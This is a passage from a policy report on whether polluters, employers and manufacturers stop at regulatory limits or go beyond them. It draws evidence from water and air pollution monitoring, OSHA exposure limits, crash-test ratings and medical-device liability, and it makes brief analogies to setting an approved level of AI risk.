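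Horowitz argues that community pressure is the main cause of the rest. The argument starts with each plant's probability of violating its limit, which depends on its typical discharge and how much that discharge varies. If plants were only protecting themselves against fines, this probability should depend on the regulator and the cost of treatment, not on who lived nearby. Horowitz found no difference between federally regulated and state-regulated plants. But the income and ethnic make-up of the surrounding community had large, if imprecisely measured, effects, and Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz also found that plants in richer communities were less likely to violate their limits.

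The link to income is suggestive, but it could have other explanations. Rich towns can afford better equipment and more skilled operators, so their plants might do better even if nobody complained. Another possible cause, according to Horowitz, is that some managers do not realise how far they are overcomplying because month-to-month swings hide it.

Between 10% and 25% of the plants in the sample were not overcomplying, and some committed serious violations. Horowitz warns that community pressure works mainly in well-off places and would be a poor substitute for regulation elsewhere.

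How far polluters go below the limit also seems to depend on outside scrutiny. Chakraborti's *Effects of Water Quality Monitoring on Plant-Level Pollution* studied 264 large municipal plants in Pennsylvania, South Carolina and Virginia between 1990 and 2010. After monitoring of the surrounding water fell by 70%, the affected plants increased their discharges of organic waste by 18% to 39% relative to a comparison group. This is a large increase, but it can still leave a plant well below its limit. A plant at 20% of its limit would reach only about 28% if its discharges rose by 39%.

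### How tradable permits would remove the margin

Under an ordinary permit, a plant can't use a good month to make up for a bad one. If its limit is 30 units a month and it discharges 6 in May and 36 in June, it has broken the law in June even though it averaged 21.

Trading would change this. The plant could sell permits for the 24 units it didn't use in May and buy permits for the extra 6 in June. If plants have bad months at different times, somebody will usually have permits to sell. A plant could therefore aim to discharge 30 units on average without risking a violation, and Horowitz expects total pollution would rise substantially. If every plant that now averages 6 units went up to 30, pollution would be five times higher with the same permitted total.

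Community pressure might restrain some plants, but Horowitz notes that nobody knows how it would work under permit trading. Even if it still restrained them, it might not reduce total discharges. A sewage works that stayed at 18 units to please its neighbours would have unused permits for another 12, and if it sold them, another plant would discharge those 12 units instead.

The prediction assumes that regulators would issue permits equal to the old limits. A regulator that knew plants were discharging a fifth of their limits could issue far fewer permits and keep pollution where it was. Firms would also keep some margin if their bad months tended to coincide, since heavy rain can disrupt every sewage works in a region and leave them all looking for permits at once. With those qualifications, trading is a clear case in which firms would stay less far below a limit because they could cheaply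 buy permits to cover any excess.

### The rule against letting clean air get dirtier

The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to national limits on common air pollutants. Primary standards protect health, and secondary standards protect things like crops, buildings and visibility. Some parts of the country already had cleaner air than the standards required, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to decide whether to let pollution there rise to the limits.

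The EPA issued a regulation under which a state's plan for a clean area only had to keep pollution from exceeding the secondary standard, so the air could get dirtier until it reached that level. Its administrator, William Ruckelshaus, told Congress he believed he lacked the power to require more. As Time magazine explained, this left a loophole, because companies could move their plants to states with cleaner air as long as they stayed under the federal limits.

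The Sierra Club and three other environmental groups sued Ruckelshaus. In *Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus*, Judge John Pratt (1972) held the regulation invalid. The Act's stated purpose was to "protect and enhance" air quality, which Pratt took to mean that air already cleaner than the standards should stay that way. A Senate report on the bill had said so explicitly. Another EPA regulation also said that the standards should not be taken to allow significant deterioration anywhere.

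The Supreme Court split evenly on the case in 1973, which left the ruling in place, as Judge Skelly Wright recounted in *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The EPA then wrote rules that sorted clean areas into classes and let the managers of national parks and forests choose stricter protection. Congress added the policy to the Act in 1977. The amendments capped how far pollution could rise above its existing level in each class of area and required large new plants in clean areas to use the best available pollution controls.

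This history is evidence that a regulator can treat an approved level as permission to pollute up to it, even under a law meant to improve the air. It is weaker evidence about what firms would have done, because the court intervened before anyone could see how much the air in clean areas would worsen. The standard also applied to shared air, so new plants could raise pollution to the limit even if every existing plant stayed as clean as before.

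The standards may have left clean areas worse off than they would have been with no national standard. Companies could have built plants there anyway, but the standards gave them another reason to by making it more expensive to build in dirty areas. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) describes how a company that expands in a county that fails the standards must use the technology with the lowest possible emissions, whatever it costs. If that drives plants to clean areas, the standards backfire there by making those areas dirtier than they would otherwise have been, but they also make the dirty areas cleaner. Whether the country as a whole ends up worse off depends on the size of both effects.

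### Effort aimed at the monitors

A county fails a national air standard if the readings at any one of its monitors exceed the limit. A local official who wants to avoid the penalties therefore has a strong reason to reduce pollution around the monitors with the highest readings and much less reason to reduce it around the others.

Auffhammer, Bento and Lowe (2009), in *Measuring the Effects of the Clean Air Act Amendments on Ambient PM10*, studied readings of small airborne particles from 1990 to 2005. When the EPA listed a county as failing, particle levels at the county's average monitor showed no detectable change, but levels at monitors above the annual limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre fell by 7 to 9 micrograms, or 11% to 14%. The drop was about as large at monitors above the limit in counties the EPA hadn't listed, so the threat of being listed seems to have been enough to bring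 levels down.

Some of this reduction may have happened anyway. The comparison selects monitors for their high readings in the previous year, and an unusually bad year is often followed by a more normal one. But particle levels at the violating monitors had been rising for some time when the first listings took effect in 1990, and the trend then reversed sharply, which is hard to explain by chance.

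The monitors that already met the limit provide the most useful evidence on the objection. Their readings followed almost the same path in failing counties as in counties that passed, so listing a county as failing had no visible effect on its cleaner areas. We would expect this if officials stopped at the limit. However, there is no sign that pollution in cleaner places rose towards the limit. Average readings fell by about 10 micrograms between 1988 and 2005, both in counties that had failed at some point and in counties that never had.

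Zou found that efforts to reduce pollution were concentrated on certain days as well as in certain places. Many monitors took readings only every sixth day, and the EPA published the schedule in advance. Zou used satellite measurements to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these monitors from 2001 to 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

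Several checks support the view that people were responding to the schedule. The difference did not appear around sites that took readings every day, or around more than 800 sites that measured pollutants with no legal limit. When 490 sites closed, the difference disappeared because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored, so the low readings had not represented normal conditions.

The difference also depended on how close a county was to exceeding the annual limit. The air was over 7% cleaner on monitored days if the previous month's average had been above that limit, but no cleaner if it had been far below. Factories don't usually see the monitors' recent results, and a single factory has limited influence over a county's air, so Zou suspects that local governments coordinated some of the response. Cities were 10% more likely to issue a public air quality warning, which asks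 people to drive less and save energy, on monitored days.

Later evidence suggests the problem may be larger. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher on days when monitors on a three-day schedule were off. Zou had found almost no difference at such sites, and this disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on either figure. Monitors scheduled to run daily also missed some days, and pollution was about 4% higher on those days. Among the sites with dirtier air when the monitor was off, 18% would have gone from passing the standard to failing it if the missing days had counted.

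The Inspector General did not show deliberate cheating at any particular site. But E&E News' *Watchdog warns industry could foil air pollution monitors* reports that the evaluation cites an earlier case in which an unnamed organisation in Texas used state data to time its emissions so that a nearby monitor would detect less. The EPA has agreed to stop publishing the schedule and to screen for suspicious gaps.

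### Why the water and air findings differ

One difference is that a paper mill is fined only for its own discharges. When a county fails an air standard, every factory in it faces stricter rules, even if no single factory could have prevented the failure. A factory that cut its emissions far below its permit limit would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with its neighbours. It therefore makes sense that much of the extra effort came from officials, and that it appeared when the county was close to failing.

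The averaging period also affects how far below a limit polluters stay. A mill or sewage works can break its limit in a single bad month, so it needs a wide margin. The main annual standard for fine particles applies to a three-year average, in which good and bad months largely cancel out. A county can therefore run much closer to that limit with little risk of accidentally exceeding it. Horowitz predicted that water plants would also run closer to their limits if those limits were annual.

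The two cases also differ in monitoring. Mills have to report every month, whereas many air monitors ran only one day in six, on a public schedule. But this difference between water and air isn't fixed, as water plants also polluted more when monitoring of the surrounding water declined.

None of these studies observed the same polluters without a limit, so they are better evidence about whether firms stop at a limit than about whether the limit increases pollution. The mills' response to fines is some evidence that it doesn't, because tougher enforcement reduced pollution even among mills already well below their limits. The continued improvement of clean areas is also evidence that it doesn't, but weaker than it might seem, because the rule against significant deterioration had been part of the Clean Air Act for over a decade when Auffhammer and colleagues' data begin. Their results therefore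 can't show whether the air would have stayed clean if the national standard had been the only protection.

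## Do employers stop at the legal exposure limit?

Many chemicals in American workplaces have two limits on how much workers may breathe in, a legal limit and a stricter one that experts recommend but nobody enforces. An employer that cared only about the law would ignore the recommended limit, so these chemicals allow a comparison that the pollution studies couldn't make. About three-quarters of the chemical plants that federal inspectors tested between 2003 and 2009 met the recommended limits in every test. But plants seem to have responded far more to changes in the law than to changes in the recommendations.

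### How the limits got stuck in 1971

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets the legal limits, which it calls permissible exposure limits. Most cap a chemical's average concentration in the air over a working day. If an inspector measures more than that, OSHA can fine the employer.

Congress created OSHA in 1970 and, for its first two years, let it adopt existing standards without the usual procedures. OSHA took most of its limits from a list published in 1968 by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association of occupational health specialists. Howard, in *Setting Occupational Exposure Limits*, writes that the research behind the list dated largely from the mid-1960s and that many of the values had not been rigorously reviewed since the late 1940s. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, Congress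 knew that these first limits might be out of date and expected OSHA to strengthen them. Yet FACOSH (2019), a council that advises on federal workers' safety, describes them as unchanged since 29 May 1971, though a few have changed.

To change a limit, OSHA has to prove things it didn't have to prove when it adopted the original list. In 1980 the Supreme Court considered OSHA's attempt to lower the benzene limit from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had found that benzene causes leukaemia and that the evidence showed no safe level of exposure. The leading opinion still required OSHA to show that workers faced a significant risk at the existing limit. OSHA must also show that industry has the technology to comply, or could reasonably develop it, and that the cost wouldn't threaten the industry's long-term profitability.

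In 1989 OSHA tried to update the whole list at once, lowering the limits for 212 chemicals and adding limits for 164 more (OSHA, *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)*, 2014). Both industry and labour groups challenged the rule, and in 1992 a federal appeals court struck it down because OSHA hadn't shown in enough detail that each new limit would eliminate a significant risk and be feasible in every industry that used the chemical. Howard points out that the court regarded the rule as hundreds of unrelated limits in one package, but didn't forbid OSHA to regulate chemicals in groups. In 1993 OSHA went back to enforcing the 1971 limits.

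Hardly anyone defends those limits. Even the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wrote to the government in 2011 to support updating them. In 2013 OSHA called its own limits "out-of-date and inadequately protective" and published stricter ones alongside them, according to Crowell & Moring's *OSHA Introduces Voluntary Workplace Chemical Exposure Standards* (2013). But it could enforce only the old ones. OSHA has updated or added about three dozen chemical standards since the early 1970s, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Legal does not mean safe*.

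An approved limit can therefore stay in force after the evidence behind it is out of date. OSHA didn't have to prove that each of its 1971 limits was right, but to replace one, it has to make a separate case for that chemical. Workers may still have been better off with the old limits than with none, but the government ended up enforcing limits that allowed more exposure than it considered acceptable. The same could happen with the first approved level of AI risk, which would be based on estimates that are still unreliable.

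### What inspectors found in chemical plants

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2012), in *Protecting Workers from Adverse Chemical Exposure*, studied about 19,500 test results for 75 chemicals from OSHA inspections of 1,103 chemical plants between 1984 and 2009. Workers wore sampling devices during these inspections, and a government laboratory analysed what the devices collected. ACGIH has kept revising its recommended exposure limits, and by the end of the period they were stricter than the legal limits for 52% of these chemicals, up from 44% in the late 1980s.

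The median result was 0.06% of the legal limit. Three-quarters of the results were below 5% of the limit, and nine in ten were below about 31%. The 4.3% that exceeded the limit averaged 7.6 times the limit.

Few results fell just below the limit, where we would expect them to cluster if employers stopped there. The 95th percentile was 83% of the limit, so fewer than 1% of results can have fallen between 83% and 100%. Exposure varies from day to day, which would blur any cluster, but if many plants had aimed just below the limit, more results should still have fallen in that range.

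The low median is weaker evidence of employers' efforts to reduce exposure than it looks. About 40% of the results were zero. Inspectors don't always know which chemicals a worker is exposed to, and they can test for several with one device, so some of the zeros probably came from chemicals the worker wasn't handling.

The figures for whole plants are more useful. These are for 2003 to 2009:

| Result of inspection | Share of plants |
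|---|---|
| Every test met the recommended limits | 74.8% |
| At least one test exceeded a recommended limit | 23.4% |
| At least one chemical fell between the recommended and legal limits | 18.1% |
| At least one test exceeded a legal limit | 14.4% |

The last three groups overlap, because a plant can have one chemical between the two limits and another above the legal one.

The objection applies most directly to the 18.1% of plants that, for at least one chemical, obeyed the law but exposed workers to more than the experts recommended. But not all of these plants were close to the legal limit. If the recommended limit for a chemical is a tenth of the legal one, a plant at 20% of the legal limit belongs in this group.

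Some of these plants may have stopped at a sensible point, and it isn't certain that society would gain if all of them reduced exposure further. ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* describes the recommended limits as conditions to which nearly all workers could be exposed day after day without harm, and warns that they don't mark a sharp boundary between safe and dangerous exposure. The committees that set these limits don't currently consider the cost of meeting them, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran didn't compare costs with benefits either.

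The typical chemical plant probably has lower exposure than these figures suggest, because OSHA targets workplaces where it expects problems, and half of the inspections in the study followed complaints. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's model predicts that exposure would have met the recommended limit in about 98% of the cases that inspectors didn't test.

### How plants responded to law and to advice

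Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also estimated how much exposure changes with each kind of limit. Suppose the legal limit for a chemical was 100 units in 1980. If OSHA lowered it to 90, they estimate that average exposure would fall by about 10 units. If ACGIH recommended 90 but the legal limit stayed at 100, they estimate that average exposure would fall by only about 1 unit.

The recommendations made more difference where exposure was high. At the 90th percentile of results, exposure fell by about a fifth of the recommended amount, and at the 95th by about two-fifths. Both percentiles were below the legal limit, so some plants that were already obeying the law seem to have cut exposure further because of the advice, though by less than ACGIH recommended.

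The same study also compared chemicals whose recommended limit was stricter than the legal limit with chemicals whose two limits were equal. Exposure to the first group was lower, by nearly 30% of the legal limit. But exposure was no lower when the recommendation was much stricter than when it was only slightly stricter. The reason is unclear. Employers may respond more to the warning that a chemical is dangerous than to the number itself, or these chemicals may differ in other ways.

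The comparison between law and advice is fairly convincing. For a cut of 10 units, the reported standard errors give a 95% range of about 6 to 15 units for the response to the law and 0.4 to 1.4 for the response to advice. These ranges are too narrow because they treat every test result as independent, although results from the same inspection are likely to be similar. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran planned to correct this in later work, but only a large correction would make the two ranges overlap.

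It is less clear which plants made the cuts. Only 4.3% of the tests were above the legal limit, but those results were so high that they account for about 85% of average exposure. A change in the average therefore mainly reflects what happened at plants that were breaking the law. We can't infer that a plant at 20% of its limit would go down to 10% if the government halved the limit. Shimshack and Ward showed that even fairly clean paper mills responded to enforcement, but Finger and Gamper-Rabindran don't separately report how cleaner plants responded to legal limits.

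The estimate of the law's effect also depends on only eight chemicals, including asbestos, benzene and formaldehyde, because OSHA permanently changed the legal limits for no others in the study. Managers may have reduced exposure to such notorious substances partly because they knew the danger, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran accept that this could exaggerate the effect of the law. OSHA also usually revised these limits as part of broader standards, which imposed other duties such as testing the air, training workers and providing medical checks. Some of the fall in exposure may have come from those duties rather than from the new limits.

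Another weakness is that the study mostly compares different plants and chemicals instead of following the same plant over time, because more than two-thirds of the inspections took place at plants that appear only once in the data. Inspectors also choose which chemicals to test. Correcting for this statistically barely changed the estimated response to advice, but assuming that every untested chemical had zero exposure cut the estimate to about a fifth of its original size.

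The study can't show whether the legal limits made any plant less careful than it would have been without them, because every chemical in it had a legal limit. The failed 1989 rule might provide a better test. OSHA enforced the stricter limits for a few years and then went back to the old ones. If employers treat a legal limit as permission, exposure to the affected chemicals should have risen after 1993 relative to exposure to chemicals whose limits stayed the same. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran didn't make this comparison, and they didn't count the short-lived limits as changes in the law. Since OSHA had based those limits on recommendations, some of the response they attributed to recommendations may have been a response to the law.

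This is good evidence that expert advice is a poor substitute for a legal limit at the plants where exposure is highest. If a government approves too lax a level, also publishing a stricter recommendation will probably achieve only part of what a stricter limit would.

### Why some employers go further anyway

The advice has some effect because large firms often pay more for workers' compensation insurance when their workers make claims, though a small firm's premium mostly reflects the record of similar businesses. Insurers generally treat the legal limit as a minimum standard and also compare test results with the recommended limit.

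Lawsuits give employers only a limited incentive to reduce exposure, because in many states workers can claim compensation but can't sue their employer. Where they can sue, usually only for intentional harm or gross negligence, they can use exposure above the recommended limit as evidence. An employer below that limit can argue that the exposure was too small to have caused the illness. This works like a compliance defence, but it depends on the stricter recommended limit, so it gives the employer a reason to do better than the law requires.

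Workers can also sue the company that made the chemical, and some manufacturers have refused to sell to customers known to ignore the rules. But a manufacturer can often protect itself by supplying adequate warnings, so it may not put much pressure on its customers.

Complying with OSHA's limits doesn't always protect an employer from expensive lawsuits. According to ISHN, a trade magazine, IBM settled a series of lawsuits over toxic exposure at work even though it seems not to have broken any OSHA rule. The terms are secret, so we don't know how much IBM paid.

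Some employers probably don't aim for either limit. Howard cites an interview study of 1,000 chemical users, which found that most relied heavily on information from manufacturers and suppliers, rather than on exposure limits, when choosing precautions. If exposure at such a firm is far below the limit, the limit may have had little influence on the firm's precautions.

### Do exposures fall when the law stays the same?

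Long-run data on wood dust don't neatly fit the idea that employers reduce exposure only when they have to. If they did, exposure should fall when a limit tightens and then stay flat until the next change. *Development of a quantitative North and Central European job exposure matrix* draws on more than 12,000 measurements of wood dust in six countries, mostly from 1987 to 2007. Exposure fell by almost 8% a year, or 11-fold over the three decades that the data cover. The researchers think improvements in both technology and legislation are likely causes. The 8% figure is an average, so it doesn't rule out sudden drops after new laws.

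*Job-exposure matrix for historical exposures to rubber dust, rubber fumes and n-Nitrosamines* uses measurements from 1977 to 2002 to show that exposure in the British rubber industry fell at very different rates depending on the type of work. Dust fell by 6.3% a year in the departments that handled and mixed raw materials but by only 1% a year in curing, where workers heat the rubber to harden it. Exposure to nitrosamines, a group of chemicals that includes known carcinogens, fell by 17.9% a year in curing but by only 1.3% in mixing. All these departments were in the same country, so a general tightening of the law can't explain the differences by itself. Changes in materials and processes probably mattered too.

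Benzene exposure on Norwegian offshore oil installations also fell, by about 10% a year between 2002 and 2018, according to *Benzene Exposure From Selected Work Tasks on Offshore Petroleum Installations*. The true figure could be between 2% and 17%, and exposure did not clearly fall in either of the two kinds of task that the researchers analysed separately.

Other evidence suggests that government attention does a lot to reduce exposure. *Metalworking fluids and cancer mortality in a US autoworker cohort (1941–2015)* reports that car workers' exposure to these fluids, which cool and lubricate metal during cutting, fell dramatically in the second half of the twentieth century, and particularly fast in the early 1970s, around the time Congress created OSHA. In Sweden, average exposure fell for all six hazards covered by *Time trends in occupational exposure to chemicals in Sweden*, but most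 of the decline in silica dust and welding fumes came before 1990, and exposure to both fell only marginally afterwards. The researchers suggest that the earlier decline may reflect an intensive campaign against chemical hazards in the 1970s and 1980s.

Exposure can also rise again. The Swedish study cites research showing that silica exposure rose in Europe's industrial minerals sector between 2008 and 2012. In Australian mining, it fell until about 2005 and then increased slightly. Better technology may often reduce exposure without a stricter limit, but a government can't rely on that.

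Rules about pollution outside a plant may also reduce workers' exposure inside it. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Mandatory disclosure of plant emissions into the environment and worker chemical exposure*, studied 1,333 chemical plants after the United States began requiring plants to publish their emissions of toxic chemicals. The highest exposure found in an inspection, relative to the legal limit, fell by 11%. Equipment that leaks less may protect both workers and the environment, which would make this a joint reduction. Plants in industries that cut their emissions more also had 6.5% to 8% lower exposure in the preferred analyses. However, this difference wasn't statistically significant in every model, so the programme may not have caused the fall.

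### The action level

Many of OSHA's more detailed standards also set an action level, often half the legal limit. For benzene, the limit is now 1 part per million and the action level is 0.5. An employer whose readings fall between the two is obeying the limit but must test the air every year and offer medical examinations to workers who are regularly exposed. If the readings are below 0.5, the employer can stop routine testing and avoid most of those examinations.

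Action levels exist partly because a single reading just below the limit is weak evidence that exposure stays below it on other days. If exposure varies from day to day as much as monthly discharges did in the sewage works example, a worker whose typical exposure is half the limit will exceed it about one day in six.

The action level also gives employers a reason to reduce exposure below the limit. If there were only a limit of 1, an employer at 0.7 would gain nothing under the rule by reducing exposure further, but with an action level of 0.5, it can save the cost of the tests and examinations by getting below 0.5. It doesn't have to make that reduction, whereas employers whose workers are exposed to radiation generally have to keep reducing doses even below the limit. Once exposure is safely below 0.5, the employer gains nothing more under the rule by reducing it further, so it may stop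 there.

If action levels work this way, exposure readings should cluster a little below half the legal limit, but no published study seems to have tested this. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data, more than nine in ten readings were below half the limit, but most of the 75 chemicals had no action level, so the results don't settle the question. A fairer test would compare similar chemicals with and without an action level, and check whether exposure fell towards half the limit after OSHA introduced one.

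## Do manufacturers stop at the product standard or the safety test?

Carmakers often exceed the legal minimum for safety, but their extra effort tends to follow the tests that outsiders publish. In 2016 crash tests of seven small SUVs that protected the driver well, only one also earned a good result for the front passenger. Medical devices bear on a different part of the objection, because official approval protects the makers of some devices from lawsuits. The best study of this protection found that devices became safer after their makers lost it, though there are several reasons to be cautious about the result.

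### Safer for the driver than for the passenger

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by American car insurers, crash-tests new cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor, but it can't keep a car off the market. In 2012 it added a small-overlap test, in which only a quarter of the car's width hits a barrier, as when a front corner strikes a tree. Such crashes miss the main front structure of a typical car. IIHS tested only the driver's side, because a car on the road always has a driver but not always a passenger.

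By 2016, 13 manufacturers had responded by changing the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). IIHS then ran 40 mph crash tests on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. In the table, intrusion means how far the crash pushed the car's structure into the space where people sit.

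| Model | Passenger-side result | Compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly weaker structure |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical structure, but the dummy's head slid between the airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; the pillar holding the door hinges tore off |
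| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

Some of these differences may have causes other than designing for the test. The gaps for the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be chance, and the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals may strengthen the driver's side of any car. But the other four SUVs with weaker passenger sides had much larger gaps. The RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the two sides once engineers removed the bumper covers. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but IIHS thinks their makers probably used thicker or different material on the driver's side only.

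The best evidence that testing made the difference comes from an older IIHS test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier. When IIHS ran that test on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, both did well enough for a good rating. Many cars are designed for sale around the world, and countries where the driver sits on the right run a similar test on that side. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and the RAV4 protected its passenger badly in that kind of crash, which nobody had been testing on the passenger's side.

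IIHS had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly, so it would be unfair to call this cheating. IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and in a later round five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. The sample is small, and IIHS didn't pick the models at random, but the rise from one in seven is what we would expect if makers improve whatever the ratings cover.

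A carmaker that strengthens only the driver's side is neglecting a risk that nobody measures, which is different from stopping at the limit. Adding a passenger-side test apparently helped passengers, which a stricter driver-side test would not have done. AI developers could neglect unmeasured risks in the same way if they chose which tests to run on their own models.

The crash tests also don't show that the driver-side rating made passengers less safe than they would have been without it. IIHS compared the two sides of the same car, not the passenger's side before and after 2012. Makers may have left the passenger's side unchanged.

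### Ratings with a top grade

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for cars, and its New Car Assessment Program awards up to five stars for performance in tests. A carmaker can legally sell a car with few stars if the car meets the standards. The stars therefore give carmakers an incentive to exceed the legal minimum, which a pass-or-fail rule does not.

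But a car that barely earns the top grade gets the same rating as one that does much better. By 2016, most models had earned a good rating in IIHS's older 40% overlap test for more than a decade, and no vehicle had scored lower for over four years. A maker that cared only about ratings would have had no reason to improve further on that test. IIHS presents its small-overlap test as a follow-up to the older test's success, and the new test gave makers another reason to improve.

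A graded rating can lead manufacturers to go well beyond the legal minimum on safety, but only if someone keeps making the top grade harder to earn. It is hard to tell how much federal star ratings alone have improved safety, because carmakers also face IIHS ratings, lawsuits and demanding customers.

### Automatic braking before the law required it

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when sensors detect an imminent crash. In 2016, before any federal rule required it, IIHS and NHTSA persuaded 20 carmakers to promise it on at least 95% of their new cars and light trucks. The deadline was 2023 for vehicles rated at up to 8,500 pounds and 2026 for those up to 10,000 pounds. All 20 met both targets, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

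Some manufacturers went further than they had promised. The 2026 target applied to all of a manufacturer's vehicles up to 10,000 pounds combined, so a manufacturer could have met it while leaving many of its heavier vehicles without the system. Five of the 20 manufacturers make vehicles in the heavier group for the American market, and three of them (Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis) fitted the system to all of those vehicles.

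The promise didn't require the brakes to be very good. In tests at 12 and 25 mph, a system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in either test or by 5 mph in both. A car could pass even if it hit the obstacle at 15 mph in the 25 mph test. Makers also had to attest that their driver warnings met some of NHTSA's timing requirements.

Many current systems do much better than this. IIHS started testing how well cars avoid pedestrians in 2019 and later added tests in the dark. In 2024 it replaced its original vehicle-to-vehicle test with one that uses higher speeds and adds motorcycles and lorries as targets. IIHS partly credits its pedestrian tests for the fact that today's systems can usually detect people on foot. This is encouraging because pedestrians aren't the carmaker's customers, though drivers don't want to hit anyone, so buyers may have wanted the feature anyway.

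The legal mandate is far more demanding than the promise. NHTSA's 2024 rule requires systems that can avoid hitting another vehicle at up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and activate at up to 90 mph. Large carmakers have until September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving them until September 2031, and small manufacturers until September 2032. The proposal was still open to public comment in early December.

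NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that automatic emergency braking "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests under NHTSA's star-rating programme, the systems in 2025 models still struggled to avoid contact at high speeds and in poor light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the extension "an unnecessary delay".

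The spread of automatic braking is strong evidence that firms will do more than the law requires, but weaker evidence that they would improve without outside pressure. They had made a public promise with a deadline, IIHS was rating their systems, and after 2024 they knew a mandate was coming. They also haven't yet reached the performance the government wants, perhaps because the engineering is hard. But if a regulator grants more time whenever technology lags, carmakers have less reason to hurry, which is a version of the ratchet effect. There is no evidence that they deliberately held back here.

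### How a minimum standard can push better firms higher

In Ronnen's model, firms first pay to develop a product of a certain quality and then compete on price. A minimum standard that forces the cheaper firms to improve their products can lead the better firms to improve theirs too, because they try to stay ahead.

A simple version with two firms, using numbers that are not Ronnen's, shows how this works. Buyers differ in how much they care about quality. A buyer gets a benefit of θs − p from a product of quality s at price p, where θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Developing a product costs s²/2, and making each copy costs nothing. If H is the better firm's quality and L the cheaper firm's, price competition leaves the better firm with revenue of

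4H²(H − L)/(4H − L)²

The better firm chooses H to maximize this revenue minus its development cost of H²/2. When a standard raises L, the better firm earns less, but a small increase in H adds more to its revenue than before.

| | No minimum | Minimum of 0.08 | Minimum of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper product's quality | 0.048 | 0.080 | Firm leaves the market |
| Better product's quality | 0.253 | 0.260 | 0.250 |
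| Better product's price | 0.108 | 0.097 | 0.125 |
| Share of potential buyers who buy | 79% | 81% | 50% |

With a minimum of 0.08, the better product improves by about 2.5%, although it was already more than three times as good as the law required. Its price falls by 10%, and more people buy. With a minimum of 0.10, the cheaper firm can't earn back its development costs and leaves. The remaining firm then has no rival, so it sells a slightly worse product at a higher price than it did with no standard. To improve the better product, the standard has to be high enough to affect the cheaper firm but not so high that it drives that firm out.

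The result also depends on how many firms there are and how they compete. In *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, Valletti (2000) found that a mild standard always reduces total welfare when firms choose how much to produce instead of what price to charge. Pezzino found that with three such firms, a standard raises average quality but still lowers welfare if all the firms are domestic. Earlier work had found that a standard does not raise average quality when more than two firms compete on price. Ronnen argues that the case for standards is stronger for safety products, because a safer product can also benefit people who didn't buy it.

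Buyers also have to be able to tell which product is better. They can't do this for small-overlap protection on the passenger's side unless somebody tests it, since even engineers couldn't reliably judge it by looking under the bumper covers. Published ratings can give buyers the information that the model assumes they have. For example, once nearly every car has automatic braking, a maker can stand out only by having a better system, and buyers need test results to know which system is better. However, none of the evidence on cars tests Ronnen's explanation directly, and makers might have improved their brakes for other reasons.

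### What happened when approval blocked lawsuits

In 2008 the US Supreme Court created something close to a natural experiment on the compliance defence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires clinical evidence before approving the riskiest medical devices, a process called premarket approval. Most moderate-risk devices go through a lighter review, known as 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In Riegel v. Medtronic, the court ruled 8 to 1 that premarket approval protects a device's maker from many lawsuits under state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* explains that the approval bars claims such as negligent design or labelling if they would impose requirements beyond the FDA's. Devices that went through 510(k) did not get this protection.

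Firms seem to have responded to the reduced liability for fully approved devices after 2008. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits over these devices fell after 2008 compared with lawsuits over high-risk 510(k) devices. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that approvals rose more in high-risk product categories than in low-risk ones. But neither finding shows that devices became more dangerous. More approvals could mean that firms took less care, or that the fear of lawsuits had been keeping useful devices off the market.

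Recall figures don't settle the question either. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28,556 devices from 2008 to 2017. At any given time, fully approved devices were 2.7 times as likely as 510(k) devices to face a recall, and 7.3 times as likely to face a high-risk one. The FDA requires full approval for riskier devices, so we would expect them to have more high-risk recalls even if Riegel had changed nothing. The study also has no data from before the ruling.

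Galasso and Luo provide some indirect evidence that lawsuits make devices safer. They followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. Devices introduced during a major lawsuit over the same type of product led to fewer reports of injury and death than earlier devices, and those introduced after the lawsuit led to fewer still. Firms also filed more safety-related patents during the lawsuit. However, the researchers didn't know how often doctors used each device, and a rarely used device will produce few reports.

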